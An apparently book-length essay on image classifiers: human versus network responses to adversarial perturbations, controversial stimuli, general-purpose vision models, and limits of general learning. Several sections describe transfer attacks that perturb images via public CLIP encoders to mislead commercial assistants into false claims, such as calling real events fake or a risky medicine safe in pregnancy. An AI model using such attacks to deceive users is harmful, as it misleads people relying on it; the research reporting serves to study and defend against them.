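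A fair test sometimes requires different pictures for people and networks. In one study, people's ability to name an object from a small patch of a photograph dropped suddenly once the patch shrank below a certain size, while networks got worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit a network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

Firestone also describes a difference that seemed to survive such checks. Nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Some researchers blamed the networks' lack of feedback connections. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The failure of these nine networks, trained as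 they were, can't show that no network could do the task.

### A glimpse of a perturbed image

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on attack transfer. They computed perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The photographs came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each perturbation was meant to make a picture look like the other category in its pair. Pixel values could change by up to 32/255 of their full range, so people could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still gave the original label.

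The definition used so far requires that people give the perturbed image the same label as the original, so a perturbation that changes a person's answer isn't an adversarial example. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the answer people give with unlimited time as the right one. A different answer after a glimpse then counts as a mistake.

Each of the 38 participants saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons. A rapid series of random patterns followed each picture to interrupt processing. For comparison, some pictures carried the same perturbation upside down. This flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. On pictures of cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse with the upright perturbation than with unaltered pictures, and 22 of 35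 did worse than with the flipped one.

A perturbation might cause mistakes just by hiding a useful detail, such as the outline of an ear, and a flipped perturbation would no longer cover that detail. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb an image of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Participants chose the targeted label more often than chance in all three pairs, so the perturbation did more than hide details.

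The effect was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report what appear to be the same data, and estimate that the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped version. The attacks fooled the two test networks, which were not used to compute the perturbations, 57 to 89% of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test for cats and dogs without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones. The researchers accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

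### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested people with small perturbations and no time limit. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other. In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Since both pictures obviously show an omelette, any consistent preference has to come from the perturbations.

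The four perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. At 2/255, the 389 participants chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. The effect was very small but too consistent to be chance. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose the favoured version on 85.3% of trials. A person could score 52% by following the perturbation on only 4% of trials and guessing on the rest, but would need to follow it on about 71% to score 85.3%. The bias grew with the budget, and across all four budgets people chose the favoured version about 56% of the time.

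Although the perturbations biased participants' choices between two nearly identical pictures, participants made few errors when asked what a single perturbed picture showed, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. Such perturbations usually change a network's answer completely.

In another experiment, people compared perturbations from a transformer and a convolutional network with almost equal ImageNet accuracy. They more often thought the transformer's version looked like the target. The transformer's perturbations also contained more edges, which was weakly related to people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real information about the label. However, most of these perturbations were computed on several networks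 at once, which favours patterns the networks share. The results therefore provide little evidence about perturbations that exploit the quirks of one network, like those Nakkiran made.

### Bananas and crocodiles

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object to citing the 2018 experiment as proof that adversarial examples exist for humans. Participants saw the images so briefly that they got only about 75% of answers right (guessing would give 50%) even without a perturbation. The experiment also used only pairs of similar things, while an attacker can make a network give almost any label to almost any photograph.

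Wichmann and Geirhos propose a stricter test. A change of at most 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.6/255, was enough to make a ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas "African crocodile". They conjecture that no change of that size could fool people in the same way. To refute this, people would have to choose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Optical illusions don't count, because they depend on very particular designs and can't be added to an arbitrary photograph.

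Their main reason is that people recognise objects largely by shape, and tiny changes to pixels can't alter an object's outline much. This is plausible, but the conjecture is hard to test. Every perturbation in these experiments was computed on networks, and targeted attacks computed on one network often fail on another, even when each is easy to fool for someone who has its weights. People could have a similar weakness that no one is able to find, though there is no evidence that they do.

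### Guessing the machine's label

Classifiers also give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess those labels. They ran eight experiments with about 200 or 400 people each. Participants saw images that had fooled a network and, in most of the experiments, had to predict its answer. The first experiment used 48 patterns made to fool AlexNet. For each pattern, people chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

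For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was usually between 80 and 90%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that this share can be high even when agreement is low. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average. The original analysis counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network.

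Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people chose the network's label. The table shows seven of the eight experiments. The eighth also used 48 labels and gave almost the same result.

| Images | Choice | Agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Odd patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6 | 50 |
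| Odd patterns | 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Static | 8 images for a given label | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Perturbed digits | 9 other digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5 | 50 |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6 | 50 |

Overall agreement between participants and the network was above chance throughout, but when participants chose from 48 labels, none of the 335 matched the network on half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. For example, one that the network labeled a chainlink fence looked like a chainlink fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

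People may have ruled out labels that had nothing in common with the picture, then guessed. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the odd patterns and chose alternative labels that also suited them. The network labelled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano", so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Guessing would give 25%. The network gave its own label a probability above 99%, even though all of these alternatives were among the labels it could choose. In another experiment, people did no better than chance on static that Dujmović and colleagues had generated.

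They chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not a typical level of agreement either. The two studies suggest that people can often tell which label best suits an odd image when the alternatives are clearly worse, but rarely find enough in the image to single out the network's label.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express this difference, so the answer "bagel" might mean only that the image resembles a bagel more than anything else on the list. They also doubt that people could recognise which label a perturbation made of thousands of tiny changes is meant to produce, perhaps because human eyesight is too limited. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because classifiers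 also fail after obvious changes, such as a new colour or pose, that people see clearly and ignore.

### Images made to divide robust classifiers

Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to tiny changes, so it might also bring their categories closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with two convolutional networks and two transformers. All four were trained on ImageNet to resist changes of up to 4/255, and had robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. The test images were "controversial stimuli", which are images made so that two classifiers confidently disagree. Each one took four steps to make:

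1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target label, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. Use BigGAN, an image generator, to turn lists of 130 numbers into pictures.
3. Score each picture by −log(*p*) − log(*q*), where *p* is the first classifier's probability for "lion" and *q* is the second's for "race car".
4. Adjust the numbers to lower the score, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

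The score is 0.21 if both classifiers assign a probability of 0.9, but 2.41 if one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, so a low score requires both to be confident. Earlier researchers altered pixels directly, and their images often became unrecognisable when both networks were robust, but every BigGAN picture contained something that looked like an object. The search also needed no gradients, so hidden gradients could not distort it.

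For each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered label pairs, Reznik and colleagues kept the three images on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly, 1,008 in total. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, so every image got ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target labels, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The classifiers were restricted to the same two labels. Neither the permitted answers nor a brief glimpse can therefore explain a difference between people and classifiers here.

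| Who or what predicts a participant's choice | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| A classifier, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| The same four classifiers, on images made to divide two others | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7 to 73.2 (average 67.3) |
| One other participant | 81.3 |
| The majority of the other participants, on images made to divide a given classifier from another | 85.0 to 86.8 |

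The figures in the first row stayed close to 50% even for images on which all ten participants agreed and for answers that participants called certain. On a finer measure that took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people only weakly, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### What the disagreement measures

Each image was made so that two classifiers give it opposite answers, and each participant therefore agrees with exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four classifiers had to be about 50%, however much they resemble people in general, but the experiment could show whether any of them did better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with as much variation as real people show. That classifier matched 85.5 to 87.9% of the simulated choices. No classifier came close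 to that with real participants, so none of them has learned people's categories.

Testing classifiers on images they disagree about is a severe test, because even a classifier that nearly always agrees with people can fail it. Suppose two classifiers each agree with people on 99% of 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and the 100 that each gets wrong are all different. The classifiers then disagree with each other on 200 photographs, and on those each agrees with people only half the time. Searching for disagreements is an efficient way to find a classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the classifier would make them on ordinary photographs.

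The results for the 17 further classifiers are a better guide to general agreement, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use those classifiers to make or select the images. The 17 classifiers matched an individual participant 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. Their everyday agreement with people may still be higher than 67.3%, because they were trained for the same task as the original four and may share some of their mistakes. Images that mislead one robust classifier could therefore mislead others. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 17 classifiers picked the right label out of 1,000 for 70 to 80% of images.

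The images also weren't designed to make people disagree with one another. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion that each person may have their own weaknesses, which researchers can't find because they can't search for images that fool a particular individual. The comparison with the 17 classifiers partly addresses this concern, since the images weren't designed to target those classifiers either.

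Wichmann and Geirhos describe other evidence that doesn't depend on images selected for disagreement. In 2021, researchers compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images. Two networks beat people on an overall measure of robustness. But even the best networks' errors matched people's only about half as closely as one person's errors matched another's.

### Where robust networks do resemble biological vision

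Robust networks still have more in common with human vision than ordinary ones do in some respects. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Golan and others that made controversial images from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about an image, people tended to side with the robust one. Other researchers found that image changes computed on robust networks also influenced people's answers and the activity of visual areas in monkeys' brains. A 2026 study found that robust networks gave stronger control over that activity than ordinary ones did. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, robust networks also rely on shape more than earlier networks do, though less than people do. They also report that robust networks do especially badly on rotated or low-contrast images.

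These similarities are compatible with the disagreements over controversial images. Adversarial training does not directly teach a classifier how to label images far from the training photographs, such as BigGAN's mixtures of a lion and a race car, although people often agree on what those show. Among the 17 further classifiers, robust accuracy was not significantly linked to agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers built from image generators, because a generator learns what images of each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. Some of these classifiers make errors similar to people's, but nobody has tested whether their categories match people's more closely on ImageNet.

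## Whether general-purpose vision models escape these limits

A general-purpose vision model takes its task from a prompt, so one network can name a dog's breed, identify its posture and outline it. Such models have largely removed the need to train a new last layer for every question, although models trained on a particular dataset usually still outperform them on that dataset. Small perturbations still fool general-purpose models. In tests published between May and November 2026, altered photographs misled leading commercial assistants in 3% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, the size of the change and how the researchers scored the answers.

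### Labels written as text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, moved the list of labels out of the network. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million captioned images from the web. Each training step measures the similarity between every image and every caption in a batch as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the batch's captions as the possible labels for each image and its images as the possible labels for each caption. A batch of 1,000 pairs contains 1,000 right pairings and 999,000 wrong ones, and training raises the similarity of the right ones relative to the rest.

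A user can turn CLIP into a posture classifier by writing two phrases, without labelling any pictures or changing any weights. Suppose a photograph of a corgi has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a sitting dog" and 0.27 with "a photo of a running dog". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax step, so the scores are 30 and 27, and "sitting" gets a probability of 95%. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels written as phrases, CLIP classified 76.2% of the validation images correctly, about as many as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled images.

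CLIP still has to choose among the phrases it receives, so it would classify a teapot as either sitting or running. The vision-language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer in free text instead. As Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, most of these models pass the picture through an image encoder, often CLIP or something similar. They convert the encoder's output into vectors that a language model can process along with the prompt. The language model can then judge the dog's posture, or reply that the picture shows a teapot.

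### Answers drawn as pictures

Some visual tasks, such as marking every pixel that belongs to a dog, are hard to answer in a sentence, but an image or video generator can draw the answer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture to use as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze to a green one. They then examined the eight-second video it produced.

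Researchers generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3, trying 62 tasks informally and measuring performance on seven. In the informal tests, they ran each task 12 times and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 completed a wide range of these tasks at least some of the time. It could pick out the cat in a picture that combined a cat's shape with another texture, like those Geirhos and colleagues had used to test classifiers.

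The measured results were more mixed. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 ten attempts at detecting edges in photographs, and its best attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialist model. Part of the gap may come from the test, because Veo 3 also traced leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid in at least one of ten attempts, while Veo 2, about half a year older, solved 14%. Counting the best of ten is generous, because a model that succeeded in one attempt out of seven would reach 78% if all the mazes were equally hard.

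The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and by 64 on random patterns. A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo 3 receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model, not the video generator, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture.

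Veo 3 was not explicitly trained to do any of these tasks except removing noise. Its performance on them is therefore stronger evidence of breadth than a good score on a new dataset, but the training videos may well have included similar examples. For example, Veo 3 separated objects from their surroundings better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because so many videos use green screens.

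### New datasets or new tasks?

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Nano Banana Pro to draw its answers in a format that a program can read. They call the resulting model Vision Banana. A prompt might tell it to color every skateboard pure yellow, and the program then collects the pixels closest to that yellow.

The same approach works for distances. The colours follow a fixed path from black to white, and a point *d* metres from the camera gets the colour at position

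1 − (1 + *d*/10)⁻²

along that path. A point 1 metre away is 17% of the way along, one at 10 metres is 75% and one at 100 metres is 99%, so nearby objects get most of the colours. To recover the distance, the program reverses the calculation. In a phone photograph of a temple in Kyoto, Vision Banana placed one point 13.71 metres away, while the distance on Google Maps was 12.87 metres.

One test was Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which each pixel has one of 19 labels, such as "road" or "person". The score for a label is the overlap between the model's region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. A model that finds 80 of 100 road pixels and wrongly labels 20 others as road scores 80/120, or 66.7%. Vision Banana averaged 69.9% across all labels, and SAM 3, a model designed for outlining objects, averaged 65.2%. Neither had trained on Cityscapes. A specialist model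 that had trained on it averaged 84.2%.

Gabeur and colleagues call such results "zero-shot", meaning that the model did not train on the benchmark's own training images. But they had fine-tuned Vision Banana on the same kinds of task that they tested, such as outlining objects and estimating distances, so only the datasets were new. The closest it came to a new task was a new combination of familiar ones. It had learned to follow detailed descriptions in only one kind of outlining task, but it could also follow them in another, where it gave each crescent-shaped croissant its own colour and left out the other croissants.

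Learning these tasks did little damage to the model's original ability to create and edit images. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time for creating images and 47.8% of the time for editing them. To limit forgetting, Gabeur and colleagues had mixed a small share of the new tasks into the original training data, a precaution that also works for ordinary classifiers.

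Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, converted an open video generator into a vision model, GenCeption. A text prompt selects the type of output, such as distances or the directions that surfaces face, and the network produces it in one pass instead of the generator's usual 50. Most of the training data came from computer graphics, including 7,500 videos of animated people, but GenCeption also worked on real footage and on animals and robots. It needed 7 to 500 times less data than leading specialist models to estimate distances about as accurately.

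Training a single GenCeption network on all the tasks badly harmed its estimates of the 3D positions of people's joints, so the published score for that task comes from a version trained only on that task. The table compares general-purpose models with the best specialist models that the three studies list.

| Task | Better score | General-purpose model | Best specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
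| Detecting edges | Higher | Veo 3: 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | Higher | Vision Banana: 69.9 | 84.2 |
| Outlining each example of a named thing (SA-Co/Gold) | Higher | Vision Banana: 47.5 | 61.2 |
| Surface directions in an animated film (Sintel), error in degrees | Lower | GenCeption: 29.3 | 30.3 |
| Distances (ETH3D), relative error | Lower | GenCeption: 0.044 | 0.016 |

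The specialist models for Cityscapes and SA-Co/Gold had an advantage because they had trained on those datasets. On SA-Co/Gold, where most questions name something that isn't in the picture, Vision Banana also had help from a separate vision-language model, which decided whether there was anything to outline.

Other comparisons favour the general-purpose models, but some need careful interpretation. GenCeption scored 69.0 on MeViS, a test of finding objects in videos from a description, while the best specialist scored 60.3. Wang and colleagues write that they used none of the benchmarks' training sets, yet they list MeViS among their training data. On a similar test that is not on that list, GenCeption led by only 75.8 to 75.1. Vision Banana estimated distances slightly better than a leading specialist on average across four datasets. On nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, however,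 only 64% of its estimates were within about 25% of the true distance, compared with 84% for another specialist.

A general-purpose vision model can often answer a new question about a picture without new labelled images or further training, though its answer may be less accurate than a specialist model's. For tasks that require a precise output format, such as a map of distances, researchers have so far got the best results by first fine-tuning the model on that kind of task.

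### Perturbed pictures and commercial assistants

Broad training does not guarantee resistance to perturbations. CLIP's scores, for example, leave little margin. For the sitting corgi, the similarity for "sitting" is only 0.03 higher than the other, so a perturbation that lowered the first by 0.015 and raised the second by as much would make them equal.

Companies keep the weights of commercial assistants secret, so researchers perturb a picture so that public image encoders compute features like those of a different picture or phrase, and rely on the attack also working on the assistant. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, did this at ETH Zurich with standard methods and public versions of CLIP. They tested models from six companies, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255.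 Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the scenario.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news", then asked each model whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and a version of Gemini 3 in 100%.

In another test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would resemble the other nine. The four models that would identify people named the intended person in 22 to 54% of cases, but failed to name the real one in 84 to 96%. As with ordinary classifiers, causing any error was much easier than causing a specific one. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out because they decline to identify people as a matter of policy, so the test does not show whether they would have recognised the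 faces.

These results bear on an objection by Gilmer and colleagues, who could find no realistic attacker who needs to alter a given image imperceptibly. Zhang and colleagues argue that assistants give attackers a reason to do this, because the user sees one picture while the model responds as if it had received another. A dishonest seller, for instance, needs a product photograph that misleads the model but looks normal to shoppers. In one test, all the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. They reversed their advice after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch so that the models would take it for a luxury watch.

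This is a better example than the earlier research had, but it does not fully answer the objection. The perturbations can be visible in high-resolution pictures, and Zhang and colleagues selected the images by hand, so their success rates do not apply to arbitrary photographs. But a real attacker could also select images and test them privately before using them.

### How the score changes the result

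Larger tests use random pairs of pictures. The researchers perturb the first picture to resemble the second, then ask the assistant to describe the perturbed picture and, separately, the unaltered second one. A language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. In most of these studies, the attack succeeds if the rating is at least 0.5.

Jia and colleagues used this method in August 2026 with 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16/255. Their attack succeeded in 56 to 61% of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and averaged 66.7% across the five models. An older attack averaged 45.2% on the same models and pictures, so the success rate depends on the attack as well as the model.

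They also depend on the threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reported results for four thresholds, again with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the range across six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and summarises the rating instructions for each level.

| Lowest similarity that counts | Meaning of that level | Success rate (%) |
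| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | Related, but not very similar | 72 to 94 |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with details missing or different | 45 to 77 |
| 0.7 | Same subject and same core meaning | 27 to 59 |
| 0.9 | Nearly the same meaning | 3 to 12 |

At the strictest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning reached 15%, the highest figure for any commercial model. A report on the same altered pictures could therefore give a headline figure of 94% or 3%.

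A threshold of 0.5 seems the most sensible for judging whether the model named the wrong subject. At 0.3, the score can count an attack as a success when the descriptions only have something in common. Yuan and colleagues also tried four weak attacks, which at that threshold succeeded in at most 9% of cases on the commercial models but appeared to succeed in 54 to 68% on Gemma 3, an open model. Chance resemblances between descriptions may explain much of the Gemma 3 result. A later paper, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), uses the same lenient threshold in a table of defences, though it also shows versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude describing an altered panda as a dog.

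A threshold of 0.9 has the opposite problem. It can exclude a description of the wrong animal in the wrong setting because a detail of the target picture is missing, even though the model has made a serious mistake. A failed attack also doesn't mean that the assistant described the original correctly, as the photographs of public figures showed.

The size of the perturbation matters about as much as the threshold. In a smaller test of three commercial models, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, Yuan and colleagues found average attack success rates of 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. Many of the high attack success rates reported for assistants come from larger and more visible changes than the usual tests of robust classifiers allow.

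These attacks are targeted and made without access to the models' weights, so they do not show that assistants are 96% robust at 4/255. Only the companies can run the usual white-box test on the assistants.

### Newer models and simple defences

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues tested still newer models in *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026). With a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of ImageNet pictures against GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5, an average of 53.2%. The average was 34.3% on pictures from ObjectNet, another collection of photographs of objects.

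The average of 53.2% is lower than the 66.7% that Jia and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different pictures, attacks and rating models, so the difference does not show that assistants are becoming more robust. Shahgir and colleagues raised the average from 48.8% to 53.2% just by giving an existing attack a better starting point. The drop on ObjectNet, with the same models and attack, also shows how much the choice of pictures matters.

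Processing a picture before the model receives it gives some protection against attacks. Jia and colleagues tried six such defences, including compression and smoothing, on 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models. The average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 68.8%, and the best defence lowered it to 58.7%. A slight blur worked better against the attack of Yuan and colleagues, reducing its success rate from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4. However, in both studies the perturbations were made without accounting for the defence, so these figures probably show the most protection that such processing can give.

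### Words in the picture

Written words can mislead a general-purpose model. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person who read the label would still call the object an apple. The label is a visible change to the object, like the stickers on stop signs.

CLIP probably makes this mistake because it trained on web images and their captions, and the words in a picture often match its caption, as with a shop sign or the name on a package. Reading those words lowers the loss, just as recognising the hospital did for the X-ray classifiers. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has less opportunity to learn this shortcut because it never trains on captions. The caption training that lets CLIP accept any phrase as a label therefore also makes it more prone to this error. The apple example does not show how often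 a current assistant would make the same mistake, since an assistant can mention both the fruit and the written label on it.

Reading the text in an image can also protect a model from perturbations. Zhang and colleagues altered screenshots of news articles about an arrest so that models would name a famous businessman as the suspect. When they perturbed only the photograph, the attack failed on every model, probably because the models could read the article. The attack worked on some models when they perturbed the whole screenshot. With an article whose title gave the suspect's real name, all the models except Llama 4 Maverick still named the businessman in every attempt.

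Even then, the models could read the text. When the question asked what the article said about the person, the attack failed and the model gave the right name. Medicine packages, which have large printed names, were also hard to disguise. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32/255 for them, four times their usual limit. At that budget, five models said in all five attempts that an acne medicine was safe in pregnancy, although it can cause birth defects. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a correct warning.

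### Does longer reasoning help?

Many assistants can reason at length before they answer, which might help them detect that something is wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without this reasoning on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures.

| Model | Success without extended reasoning (%) | Success with it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 74.0 |
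| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8 | 51.0 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation disrupts the image encoder, before the reasoning starts. If the encoder's output for a panda resembles its usual output for a dog, the language model has little else to reason from. Looking the picture up online may not help either, because Zhang and colleagues found that some of their altered portraits also misled the image searches of Google, Bing and Yandex.

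The comparison covers only one simple request, to describe the image. It does not test a model that enlarges part of the picture or checks it against other information, and Yuan and colleagues leave multi-step questions for later work. The experiment with the news articles suggests that such checks could help when the picture contains readable text.

A longer answer can at least help the user notice that the model has misread the picture. When Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes, Grok recommended them over new ones and called them Air Jordans, which anyone looking at the picture could see was wrong. Similarly, Grok's long answer about a common painkiller mentioned the acne medicine that the picture had been altered to resemble. When the researchers asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong safety advice without naming the acne medicine.

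## What the failures show about general learning

Image classifiers are hard to reuse and easy to fool, and each limit is used to argue that classifiers, or neural networks in general, are far from general learning. Neither argument succeeds in its usual form. The first relies on confusing a trained network with the procedure that trained it. The second relies on the assumption that a system that is easy to fool can't be good at learning new tasks, but some of the newest models are easy to fool and still learn new tasks well.

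### The argument from reuse

1. A general learner can take up a new task with little retraining.
2. A trained classifier cannot.
3. Therefore a trained classifier is not a general learner.

The first premise is close to a definition of general learning, but "little" needs a standard. A doctor may need years of training to read X-rays well, yet we still consider doctors general learners. Whether an amount of training counts as little depends on how hard the task is and how much the learner already knew.

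The second premise is true if the classifier's weights and labels stay fixed, but mostly false if the classifier can keep training, because fine-tuning nearly always works when there are enough labelled images.

The conclusion is therefore true of a frozen classifier, but only because a frozen classifier doesn't learn anything. The learning happens in the training procedure, which uses labelled images to adjust the network's weights. With different images, the same procedure produces networks that recognise dogs, grade eye disease or sort satellite pictures. So even if each trained classifier can do only one task, that doesn't show that the procedure can learn only one.

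Part of the argument is still defensible. The procedure produces a separate narrow network for each task, and fine-tuning tends to ruin the old skill, whereas a person who learns to judge a dog's posture can still name its breed. People also do much of the work by choosing the labels and attaching them to the pictures. These differences concern how efficiently the procedure learns and how much it retains, but they don't show that it can learn only one thing.

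### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds its definition on this separation. A trained classifier is what he calls a skill program, and intelligence belongs to the system that produces such programs. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out several details, his formula is

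intelligence = average over tasks of (value × *D* ÷ (*P* + *E*)).

The value says how much a given level of skill at the task is worth. The other terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that would solve the task at that level:

- *D*, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of the solution that the best program for the training examples doesn't already contain.
- *P*, the priors, is the part that the system contains before it starts.
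- *E*, the experience, is the relevant information that the system takes in during training.

Suppose the shortest program that can name four dog breeds against any background is 1,000 bits long, and the best program for the training pictures contains 600 of those bits. *D* is then 0.4. A system that starts with 200 of the bits and takes in another 600 scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. A second system starts with the same 200 bits and takes in only 200 more, so it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1, although a breed test would not distinguish the two because they are equally accurate.

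This example is artificial, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task. The definition still helps show what a test score leaves out. A developer can raise a system's skill at almost any fixed task by adding training data or built-in knowledge, without making the system better at learning.

By this standard, the procedure that trains an ImageNet classifier is broad but inefficient. It uses about 1,280 photographs for each label, while a person can often recognise an unfamiliar animal after seeing one or two pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the person has also had years of practice at seeing and whatever abilities evolution built in. Chollet's formula counts the practice as experience and the built-in abilities as priors. The argument from reuse now supports only a claim about efficiency, and comparing one photograph with 1,280 doesn't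 show how large the difference in efficiency is.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for supervised learning in 1996, can seem to prove that general learning is impossible. A small example shows how it works. Three pixels, each black or white, can form eight different pictures. If each picture is labeled either "cat" or "dog", there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to label all eight, and each way is a possible task.

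Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for six of the eight pictures. Four tasks still fit what it has seen, because each of the two remaining pictures could be a cat or a dog. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one of these tasks, one right in two and neither right in the last, so its average is 50%. A learner that chose the less plausible label each time would also average 50%.

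Wolpert proved that every learner has the same accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight. So no learner can be good at everything, and a learner succeeds only if its assumptions suit the tasks it is given.

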